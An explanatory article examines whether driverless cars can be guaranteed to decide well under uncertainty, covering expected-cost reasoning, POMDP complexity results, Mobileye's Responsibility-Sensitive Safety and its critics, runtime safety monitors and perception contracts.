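# Can a driverless car be guaranteed to make the best decision when it is in doubt?

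## What "best" and "guaranteed" mean in driving

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it an automated driving system. Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

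On all of those miles the system had to act on incomplete information. A shape on the road may be an empty bag or a lump of concrete, and the car may reach it before any sensor can distinguish the two. Whether anybody can guarantee that the car does the best thing at such a moment depends on what "guarantee" and "best" mean, and people use each word in several senses.

### How the system works, and where doubt comes in

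No automated driving system drives everywhere. Makers design each one for specific conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or weather. The engineering body SAE International calls these conditions the system's operational design domain, according to the American standards institute ANSI (2018).

Within those conditions, the driving system works in four stages. Perception uses sensor data to identify what is around the car. Prediction estimates how those surroundings will change over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the car's path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, power and braking. Waymo's cars use three kinds of sensor for perception. Lidar measures distance with laser light to give the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The cars also use a detailed map.

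The stages can be combined. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with parts for perception, prediction and generating possible paths, and a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Some competitors prefer a single network that turns camera pixels into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, objected in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the case for a second check does not depend on it. By Waymo's description, the model that proposes a path also produces signals for checking it, so if perception misses an object altogether, the check may miss it too.

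A driverless car can be in doubt for four reasons. The first is occlusion, which means that something solid blocks the sensors' view. The standard example is a pedestrian behind a parked van. Recorded encounters with people who step out of hidden areas are scarce (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*), so a system that learns by copying human drivers has few examples to learn from.

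The software misreads other things that the sensors do pick up. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers and Krale, 2026) gives the example of a car at an intersection that must work out the colour of a traffic light from camera images, which bad weather can spoil, and listen for an ambulance.

A driverless car can also be in doubt about what other people intend. Its sensors can measure another car's position and speed, but not whether the driver is about to give way. Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash scene, where the meaning of a gesture depends on everything around it. The company uses a model trained on images and text to interpret such scenes, but concedes that it is too slow to control the car in real time. The model instead supplies hints to the faster parts of the system.

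A doubtful situation, then, is one in which the facts, other people's intentions or the applicable rule remain uncertain when the car must act.

### Three meanings of "best"

If a car drives over a dark shape that turns out to be a plastic bag, driving on was the best action in hindsight. Braking would have been best if the shape had been concrete.

People often judge drivers by hindsight after a crash, but nobody can meet that standard reliably. A car's sensors might give exactly the same readings on two roads, one with a bag on it and the other with concrete. In hindsight, the car should drive on along the first and stop on the second. But a driver, human or machine, has only the readings, and the same readings lead to the same action (or, if the driver tosses a coin, to the same odds), so the driver can go wrong on at least one of the roads. Better planning software can't fix this, but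 a better sensor or a closer look might, because the readings would then differ.

In a second sense, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities that the available information supports. Expected cost is the harm and delay of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up. A car can choose the best action in this sense and still hit something, or choose a worse one and avoid a collision by luck. The standard also applies to earlier decisions, such as how fast to approach a blind corner, because a car that approaches slowly will have more information when it gets there.

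The third meaning of "best" is good enough by the standard of a careful, competent driver, which is roughly the test in Britain's law and the UN regulation. Several different actions may pass it. A choice can also meet this standard but fail the second, or the reverse. A car whose lidar detects a shape at night that no human would see could ignore the shape and still do as well as a careful driver. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow may do the best its poor information allows, where any careful driver would have braked. Both standards require only what a driver could have done at the time, which is why they are the ones anyone can fairly apply.

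### An object ahead

An invented example shows what "best on the information available" involves. An object on the road is solid with probability *p*, and the car has three options.

- Driving on costs 100 if the object is solid and nothing if it is not.
- Braking hard costs 3 either way, for the jolt and for the risk that the car behind runs into the back.
- Easing off costs 20 if the object is solid, because the impact is slower, and 1 if it is not, for the delay.

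The expected loss is 100*p* for driving on, 20*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 19*p*, for easing off, and 3 for braking. Driving on and easing off have the same expected loss when 81*p* = 1, which puts *p* at about 1.2%. Easing off and braking have the same expected loss when 19*p* = 2, which puts *p* at about 10.5%. So the car should drive on when *p* is below 1.2%, ease off between the two thresholds, and brake above 10.5%.

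| Probability that the object is solid | Driving on | Easing off | Braking hard | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 3 | Driving on |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.19 | 3 | Driving on |
| 2% | 2.00 | 1.38 | 3 | Easing off |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.95 | 3 | Easing off |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.90 | 3 | Easing off |
| 20% | 20.00 | 4.80 | 3 | Braking hard |

A computer does this sum instantly and without error, but the value it uses for *p* can be wrong. That value is part of what engineers call the system's belief, the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world. If the true figure is 1.5% and the car uses 1%, it drives on when it should have eased off, even though its arithmetic is correct.

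That slip matters little, since the two actions are almost equally good near a threshold, but larger errors can be serious. In an interview for *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017), the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon described a car that puts the chance of another driver cutting in at 0.01 when it is really 0.1, and warned that the mistake might be fatal. With the costs above, that error makes the car drive on at an expected cost of 10, when easing off would have had an expected cost of 2.9. Errors in the other direction produce false alarms, in which the car reacts to a danger that is not there. If a car brakes because it puts the chance at 12% when it is really 1%, its expected cost is 3, compared with 1 for driving on.

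The system needs calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often things happen. For example, about one in ten of the objects it gives a 10% chance of being solid should turn out to be solid. Calibration is hard to establish because a system can be right on average while underestimating danger at night and overestimating it by day. Checking calibration for rare events also takes a lot of data, because finding ten solid objects among those rated at 0.1% takes about 10,000 objects. Even good calibration isn't enough. If one object in twenty is solid, a system that gives every object a 5% chance of being solid is perfectly calibrated, but it will ease off for all of them, whether they are concrete or bags.

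Even with a perfect *p*, someone has to choose the penalties, because no measurement can determine them. If a collision is treated as ten times as bad, so that driving on into a solid object has a penalty of 1,000 and easing off into it has a penalty of 200, the thresholds drop to about 0.12% and 1%. If instead the collision penalties keep their original values but a lorry close behind raises the penalty for hard braking from 3 to 10, easing off remains the better choice up to about 47%. Real planners use such numbers. The one Jia and colleagues built adds up four weighted penalties: for abrupt changes of speed, for falling short of the destination, for speed where hidden traffic is likely, and for closeness to visible obstacles. Two cars with identical sensors and probability estimates can therefore behave differently, each optimally by its own weights.

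One way to avoid the argument about probabilities is to ignore them and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are 100, 20 and 3, so a car following this rule always brakes, whether *p* is 50% or one in a million. It would never hit the object, but it would endanger the traffic behind it. Planners that guard against everything a hidden road user could possibly do have a milder form of this problem. Jia and colleagues describe them as safe but often overly cautious, because they ignore what traffic usually does.

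In the example, the car should ease off whether the estimate is 3% or 8%, but a range of 1% to 2% straddles a threshold, so the right choice depends on where in that range the true figure lies. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) judges a driving system's doubts by whether resolving them would change the plan. By that test, the system can leave a strange object on the pavement unidentified if the car would pass it the same way whatever it was.

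### When the car decides again and again

The car in the example makes a single choice, but on the road it chooses many times a second, and each choice affects what it sees next. Suppose that *p* is 5%, and that one more camera reading will report "solid" for 90% of solid objects and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 such objects, 50 are solid and 45 of those get the report, along with 95 of the 950 that are not solid. A report of "solid" therefore raises the probability to 45 in 140, or about 32%, and the car should brake. The opposite report lowers it to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%, and the car should drive on. The average cost is 1.95 if the car acts at once and 0.92 if it waits for the extra reading, provided the reading comes in time and has no cost of its own. A good planner therefore has to include getting a better look among its options, since that is often the best one.

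The standard mathematical form for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, including what the car cannot see;
- a set of actions;
- for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow;
- a set of observations, with the probability of each observation in each state;
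- a reward or cost for what happens, and a horizon, which is the number of steps that count.

The belief gives a probability to every state. After each action, the system updates the belief using the probabilities of change, then uses Bayes' rule to correct it for the new observation, as in the camera calculation above. In symbols, if *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *o* the observation, the new probability of a state *s*′ is proportional to P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), where the sum is over all possible previous states *s*. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history of actions and observations, or equivalently for every belief. The optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected total cost, which is the exact meaning of "best on the information available".

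*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models city driving in this form. Each state includes the positions, speeds and headings of everyone on the road. The hidden part is the other drivers' intentions, represented as a set of possible future paths. The car has nine actions, each combining one of three routes, such as keeping to the lane or changing it, with a shift of one metre left, one metre right or none. Each action lasts two seconds, and the plan covers eight seconds.

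A planner's decision is optimal only for the model its designers wrote. *HyPlan* (2025), for example, assumes that other road users head straight for their goals and that the sensors make no errors about anything in view. Simplifications like these make the problem manageable, but they don't account for a pedestrian who turns round halfway across the road.

### What mathematicians have proved about the best policy

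If the car could see the full state, planning would be comparatively easy, because a computer could work backwards from the last step in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Planning is harder when part of the state is hidden, because the right action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With nine actions and, say, ten possible observations at each step, there are 90 possible histories after one step and 729,000 after three.

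Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, although nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to compute a policy in advance, the machine most likely could not, in general, look up its optimal actions efficiently on the road.

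Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that the general problem is undecidable when the horizon is infinite, which means no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell in every case whether some policy does better than a stated value. This result has limited bearing on driving because a car choosing between braking and swerving needs to look only seconds ahead. Over a finite horizon with finitely many actions and observations, an optimal policy always exists and a computer can in principle find it, but the time this takes is the practical obstacle.

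None of this rules out good approximate policies, though approximation has hardness results of its own. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) showed that, unless P = PSPACE (which few expect), no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a fixed fraction of the optimum on every problem. A designer can have speed or a guarantee of quality, "but rarely both". But Lusena and colleagues also say that on many problems the existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal. The example of the object on the road, with its two states and three actions, is a POMDP small enough to solve on paper.

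Planning is easier when observations reveal something about the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that one of the constructions behind the 1987 hardness results gives the planner no observations of that state. They assumed that observations are at least somewhat informative. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random one otherwise is good enough. They then found an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as one likes, in a time that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

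Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, got a similar result from a weaker condition that a computer can check quickly. They require a decoder, a rule for guessing the state from the latest observation, that is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. The proof uses the fact that a long run of wrong guesses is unlikely. If ρ is one half, for example, the chance of ten in a row is below one in a thousand. The planner never identifies which guess was right, but it can keep track of how long ago a right one probably came, and that takes far less memory than storing the full history.

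On a street, fog and noise fit the condition well enough, and better sensors raise ρ, but occlusion fits it badly. If fifty different arrangements of people behind a van all look the same from the car, no decoder can have more than a one-in-fifty chance of being right for every arrangement. That makes ρ small, and because 1/ρ appears in the exponent of the running time, the guarantee soon loses its practical value. The proof also assumes that errors are independent from one observation to the next, but software that mistakes a pale tarpaulin for bare road in one camera frame will probably make the same mistake in the next nine.

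Engineers use shortcuts that come with no such proof. Jin and colleagues draw many possible futures from the belief, score each action in each future, and take the action with the best average score. They report that their planner searches more than 10,000 futures, responds to high-risk encounters within 14 milliseconds, and beat leading learned planners on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The speed depends on assuming that all doubt disappears after the first action. A planner built on that assumption ignores the value of getting a better view, so edging forward to see past a van counts only as a delay.

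### Three kinds of guarantee

"Guaranteed", like "best", can mean several things. Its strictest sense in engineering is the conditional guarantee, a proof that something bad cannot happen as long as stated assumptions hold. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It covers about 7 metres before it starts braking and 16 more before it stops. If it always detects stationary objects at 30 metres and always brakes, we can prove without statistics that it will never hit one. On ice that allows a third of that braking, the same car needs 55 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the braking it assumes is no longer possible. Ermon similarly argues that if a model leaves out black ice, no amount of good reasoning will produce a safe decision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the best-known proof about driverless cars,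 is also conditional, as is the theorem of Dobson and colleagues, which assumes the planner starts with the right probabilities.

A bound on probability is a weaker guarantee, because it limits how often the bad outcome happens without ruling it out. In the example, a car with calibrated beliefs that drives on only below the 1.2% threshold will, over the long run, hit something solid in at most about 12 of every 1,000 cases in which it drives on. This bound is only as reliable as the calibration. Engineers calibrate on scenes they have already collected, so the bound applies to new scenes only as far as they resemble the old ones, and a situation is often doubtful because it resembles none of the collected scenes.

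A statistical record requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the system. It consists of a fleet's crash rate per mile, compared with that of human drivers. Waymo uses this kind of comparison to claim more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Such a record can be strong evidence that a fleet is safe, but it averages over millions of ordinary miles, on past roads and with past software, and does not show whether the car chose well in any particular doubtful moment. A fleet that braked for every bag might hardly ever hit an object, but its collision count would not show how often easing off would have been better.

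## A proof of not causing crashes: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has made the most explicit attempt to guarantee a driverless car's decisions. Its paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins by conceding that no guarantee can cover every crash. A car on a busy motorway may have other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, and if one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle cannot escape. Better software would not help, and the car cannot avoid such positions because they occur on every highway with more than two lanes.

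Their aim is therefore that the car should never cause a crash, and that it should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It puts into mathematics the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
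2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

These are common-sense rules, but a computer cannot check whether a car is cutting in "recklessly", so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced such words with limits on distances, speeds and accelerations. They then set out to prove that a car which keeps to those limits never causes a crash. They wanted a proof partly because they thought counting crash-free miles was an impractical way to establish safety.

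### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting anyone from behind has the simplest mathematics. Suppose that one car follows another along a single straight lane. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes only as hard as its maker can promise. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short. The smallest safe gap *d* is

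*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative, where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car;
- *t* is the response time, between the moment the front car brakes and the moment the rear car does;
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- *B* is the most braking the front car will apply.

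The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The next term is its braking distance from *v* + *at*, the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

In this example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration limit is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car at 8 m/s² or less. The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is close to the two-second rule. The table shows how the gap changes with each assumption. The last column gives the number of cars an hour that one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

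| Assumption changed | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Front car can stop dead | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car can promise 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Rear car can promise only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m | 720 |

If the front car can in fact brake at 10 m/s², the proof no longer covers a gap of 40.4 metres. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 23 km/h. But if the rear car holds its speed during the half-second before it brakes, instead of accelerating, it stops with 38 centimetres to spare.

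### How the proof works

The formula covers only a single hard stop, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to show that a car will go for years without hitting anyone from behind. They prove that the car starts out safe, and that whatever happens next leaves it safe.

They call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than *d*, and they define a proper response to it. For the length of the response time the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a stop while the gap is still too short, it must stay where it is. The argument then has four steps:

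1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, so at that moment it has hit nobody.
2. While the gap stays at *d* or more, it cannot hit the front car, because the gap would have to fall below *d* before it reached zero.
3. At the instant the gap falls below *d*, it is still long enough for the worst case. The proper response therefore ends, without contact, either in a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill.
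4. A stationary car waits until the gap is safe before it moves. In both cases the car is back in a safe situation, and the argument starts again.

The third step relies on the gap shrinking smoothly. A car that cuts in from the next lane can instantly reduce the gap from 60 metres to 10, so the full model also needs a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If two cars are already level and one creates the danger by drifting towards the other, it must stop drifting.

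The proof extends to heavy traffic because the car can deal with its neighbours one at a time. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change to the rules would break this approach. If a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

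They also cover junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules. A later account of the model's logic, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), explains that the model is practical because it reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now, from current speeds and distances. The account adds that nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave.

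### Where the assumptions fail

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines those assumptions. It confirms the distance formula for common situations but identifies collisions the formula does not account for. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people who wanted the model to succeed.

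The formula compares the places where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would already have collided. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres during the response time and another 1.1 metres before its speed drops to that of the front car, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. The original proof did not cover such cases because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard. This was easy to repair, and Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to do so.

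The other problems cannot be repaired this way, because they concern numbers that the car cannot know. Most cars cannot brake much harder than 10 m/s², but the car in front may have better tyres, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. The rear car's braking is uncertain too, since brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet.

How hard a car can brake depends on the slope and curve of the road and on the exact strip under its tyres. On a flat road, tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.5 allow about 4.9 m/s² of braking, more than the 4 assumed in the example. On a 10% downhill slope they allow only 3.9, because gravity pulls against the brakes, and the proof fails. Curves also use up grip, so a car with 5 m/s² of grip that needs 3 of it to hold a bend has 4 left for braking. Koopman and colleagues also describe a front car that brakes on cleared tracks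 in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), their figures give a safe gap of 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 5.9 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 9.8 m/s². The gap grows to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car can stop almost at once. No driver would keep the longer gap on a summer's day. Even that gap might not be enough in a steep icy valley, where the front car could slide up the far side and then back down into the car behind.

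The proof also assumes that the car knows both speeds and the distance. A car that never detects the vehicle ahead can't calculate the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, and rely on at least two independent sensing systems for each object. If each system makes a serious error in one hour out of 100,000, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But heavy rain can blind cameras and lidar together, and then the errors coincide far more often. Koopman and colleagues add that a run of bad readings is always possible, and that the car may have to act before it can collect enough further readings to correct them.

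Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as a flat, dry motorway at about 55 miles per hour, or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers can prove a safe gap for each region from its worst case, and the car then estimates which region it is in. It can use context, since a bridge in near-freezing weather may be icy and a ball rolling into the street often has a child behind it. Koopman and colleagues accept that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but it does at least show that the uncertainty lies in the car's estimate of which region applies. If the car estimates a 2% chance of ice, the proofs don't determine whether it should keep the gap for ice, which again depends on the probabilities and consequences.

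### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already recognised that there is no way to tell from the rear car how hard the front car can brake. A high value for *B* makes the model sounder, because fewer cars on the road will exceed it, but it also makes the driving more timid. With no limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the lane in the example carries about a third less traffic. They argued that regulators should set the values, because the values define what one driver may assume about another. Koopman and colleagues likewise recommended more work with governments and standards bodies.

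This is a sensible division of labour, but it settles who is responsible for a crash without changing how hard cars can brake. If a regulator sets the braking limit at 8 m/s², a car with racing tyres can still brake at 10 m/s². The driver behind may then be free of blame but may not be able to stop in time.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), covers what safety models may assume about other road users. Mobileye did not develop it alone: Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, and IEEE's June 2022 status report lists an engineer from Waymo as acting chair after him. The standard covers situations such as following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each situation, it lists the quantities that a safety model must put a limit on. For example, a model for following another vehicle must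 assume some maximum for how hard that vehicle can brake.

IEEE's January 2022 overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. It defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", which leaves open how high the rate must be. Choosing values is hard. In the studies the overview cites, the top speed of a pedestrian ranges from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s, roughly the pace of the fastest sprinters, for somebody running across a junction. German regulation had by then fixed one value, allowing a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the earlier example, that means keeping a distance of 45.4 metres.

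IEEE (2024) followed with guidance on how developers can find and check their own values. But IEEE's working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope, and says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard provides an agreed list of questions that developers and regulators still have to answer.

### Blameless and best

Even if every number is right, the proof establishes only that the car is not to blame, and a blameless decision can still be a poor one. In the example of the unidentified object, when the chance that the object is solid is 0.5%, braking hard is six times as bad as driving on. Under RSS, a car that brakes anyway has done nothing wrong as long as it brakes no harder than *B*, and if the car behind runs into it, the driver behind is at fault for not keeping a longer gap.

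Errors in the other direction are more serious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay put, and may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. Now suppose that easing off does 1 unit of harm through delay, but prevents 1,000 units if the pedestrian steps out. Easing off then minimises expected harm whenever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out exceeds one in 1,000, whoever has the green light. A pedestrian who is swaying at the kerb or looking at a phone is more likely to step out, but the car still has priority.

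In some crashes, nobody in the collision is to blame. A car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower cannot swerve because there is a car beside it, so it hits the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. RSS does not blame the follower, because it allows the follower to assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. Without that assumption, the follower would always need enough room to stop dead, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put at about 45 metres at 30 m/s even with very strong braking, and motorway drivers commonly leave less.

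The fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash that would be somebody else's fault, which brings blameless driving closer to the best driving. The rule applies only when the car can avoid the crash while respecting its limits towards everyone else, so it never requires a car to scrape the one beside it, even to prevent a fatal collision.

RSS therefore comes closest to the meaning of "best" as "good enough by the standard of a careful, competent driver". It rules out some actions and lets the planner choose among the rest, so a car that never leaves its parking space complies fully.

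### Monitors that overrule the planner

A proof about driving rules doesn't show that the car's software follows them. Many planners are large neural networks, which nobody knows how to verify in full. Engineers can leave the planner unverified and put a small, verified program between it and the controls. This monitor allows an action if it passes a check, and otherwise substitutes a safe one, such as braking. RSS is suitable for this check because its limits apply to the car's actions, regardless of how the planner chose them.

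In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) describe how to build such a monitor. They write equations for the car's motion and a rule that lets the car accelerate only if it could still stop before the obstacle after accelerating until its next decision. A theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, confirms that a car obeying the rule never hits the obstacle. They also derive two checks that run while the car drives. The first compares each proposed action with the rule. The second compares the car's actual movement with the equations, to catch a car that slows less than it should.

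A learning planner confined in this way can never reach an unsafe state, provided the equations are accurate. Fulton and Platzer insist on covering every disturbance within the stated bounds, even those with a probability of only 5%, because over a long drive they will eventually happen. When the second check fails, on unexpected ice for example, the guarantee no longer holds. As a reasonable best effort, their system then lets the planner try anything, and rewards it during learning for getting back to conditions that the equations describe.

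Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, favour a similar arrangement. When the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, a monitor hands over to a simpler controller, which carries out a fallback manoeuvre. The manoeuvre has to be safe from wherever the car is, so the monitor must act early, but acting too readily produces false alarms.

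Researchers are still extending RSS in this role. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. It considers the rules only from the car's side, because the car cannot control other vehicles. Communication delays lengthen the car's response time, and in the earlier example each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the safe gap.

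A monitor can also supervise an end-to-end system, a single network from camera to steering, because the only output it has to check is the proposed action. To check it, the monitor also needs distances and speeds. If these come from the same network, the monitor may inherit the network's mistakes, as Waymo's checking layer may. The monitor can have its own sensors and software instead, but then the car is no longer purely end-to-end.

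*SafeCast* (2025) builds RSS into the training of a network that forecasts how traffic will move. The limits on braking and acceleration come from recorded traffic and vary with the scene, which makes the forecasts less cautious than fixed limits would. This may well improve the forecasts, but it proves nothing about the car. Training makes the network likely to respect a limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. Recorded traffic also mostly shows how hard drivers usually brake, while the RSS proof depends on how hard they can brake.

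### Putting bounds on perception

A monitor depends on accurate measurements, so the other way to widen the proof is to include perception in it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the idea with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can still obey the speed limit by keeping the needle at least 5 below the limit.

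Computer scientists call the corresponding promise about a car's perception a perception contract. For every true state of the road, it gives a set of readings that the perception software might produce. The software's actual output must always fall inside this set, and the car must stay safe whichever reading in the set it receives. Suppose the distance reading may be up to 3 metres too long and the front car's speed reading up to 1 m/s too high. The rear car is then safe if it keeps a measured gap of 45.8 metres instead of 40.4.

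Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically. The first is much harder to prove, because fog, glare and dirt affect a neural network in ways nobody can fully describe, so engineers check it against data. Sayan Mitra, whose group developed the method, told Quanta Magazine that the result for a given network is a statistical guarantee. The part of the proof that covers perception is therefore only as reliable as the test data.

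Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts while the car is driving. Because the car does not know the true state, they apply the contract in reverse to work out all the states that could have produced each reading, and the car acts as if the riskiest of them were true. They tested this in simulation, in various kinds of weather, on a camera-based cruise control that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of the 45 scenarios where the original system had ended in a safety violation. It did not do this simply by making the car drive very slowly, since drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

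Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the contract. They had learned it from data, and it did not include all the errors that the perception software later made. They chose the scenarios because the car had failed in them, so the 73% does not measure safety on ordinary roads. The method worked where its assumption about perception held, but in more than a quarter of the scenarios it failed because the perception software made errors outside the contract.

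*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does more to address the problem of fit. It describes the system with ranges of probabilities instead of a fixed bound on error, verifies safety for those ranges, then validates the model in the setting where the vehicle will operate. Detectors for unfamiliar images, which *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) lists among existing safeguards, could also signal that a car's contract may not apply.

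Contracts are less suited than monitors to end-to-end driving. Miao and colleagues designed their method for systems with separate perception and control, where engineers can compare an estimated distance with the true one. A single network that turns pixels into steering commands need not output any distance, in which case the contract has nothing to bound. Fremont and colleagues concluded in 2021 that existing verification methods did not scale to complex learned perception, and the cruise control in the 2026 experiments is still far simpler than a robotaxi.

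### Is a conditional proof worth having?

The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends the phrase "provably safe" for a car that combines RSS, sensors with known failure rates and verified code that restrains a neural network. It argues that every proof about the physical world depends on a model, and that people build on Newton's laws even though no one can prove them. People already call a driver safe even though someone else might crash into her. On this view, the proof permanently removes a large class of failures, so engineers can concentrate on the assumptions that remain.

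The post also illustrates the main objection, which is that the proof depends on a list of conditions with no natural end. Later edits added the conditions that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing, that nobody else breaks the law in a way the car cannot avoid, and that no meteor or lightning strikes. A passenger who hears "provably safe" will not have read these conditions, and they are most likely to fail in the situations where the passenger would want the guarantee. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who works with Mitra on aircraft landing, told Quanta Magazine that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know" but turn out not to know.

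Experiments partly support both sides. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 1,000 simulated tests of a real driving system with a hesitating pedestrian, and repeated selected ones on a track with a robotic dummy. The simulations correctly predicted where the car would behave unsafely, and one of the track tests ended in a collision. But the car's path on the track differed significantly from its path in simulation, and a proof that leaves a margin of a few centimetres would not hold given such a difference.

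The claim becomes useful when developers also publish how often each assumption fails. Suppose that in 1,000 emergency stops, the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit in one, the road has less grip than assumed in two, and perception errs by more than the proof allows in five. The car can hit the vehicle in front only if an assumption fails, so it does so in at most eight stops, whether or not the failures are related. This turns the conditional proof into a bound on probability, which a regulator can compare with the record of human drivers. Developers can measure braking and grip on a test track. The figure for perception is much harder to obtain, because it depends on how often the car meets something its software has never learned to recognise.

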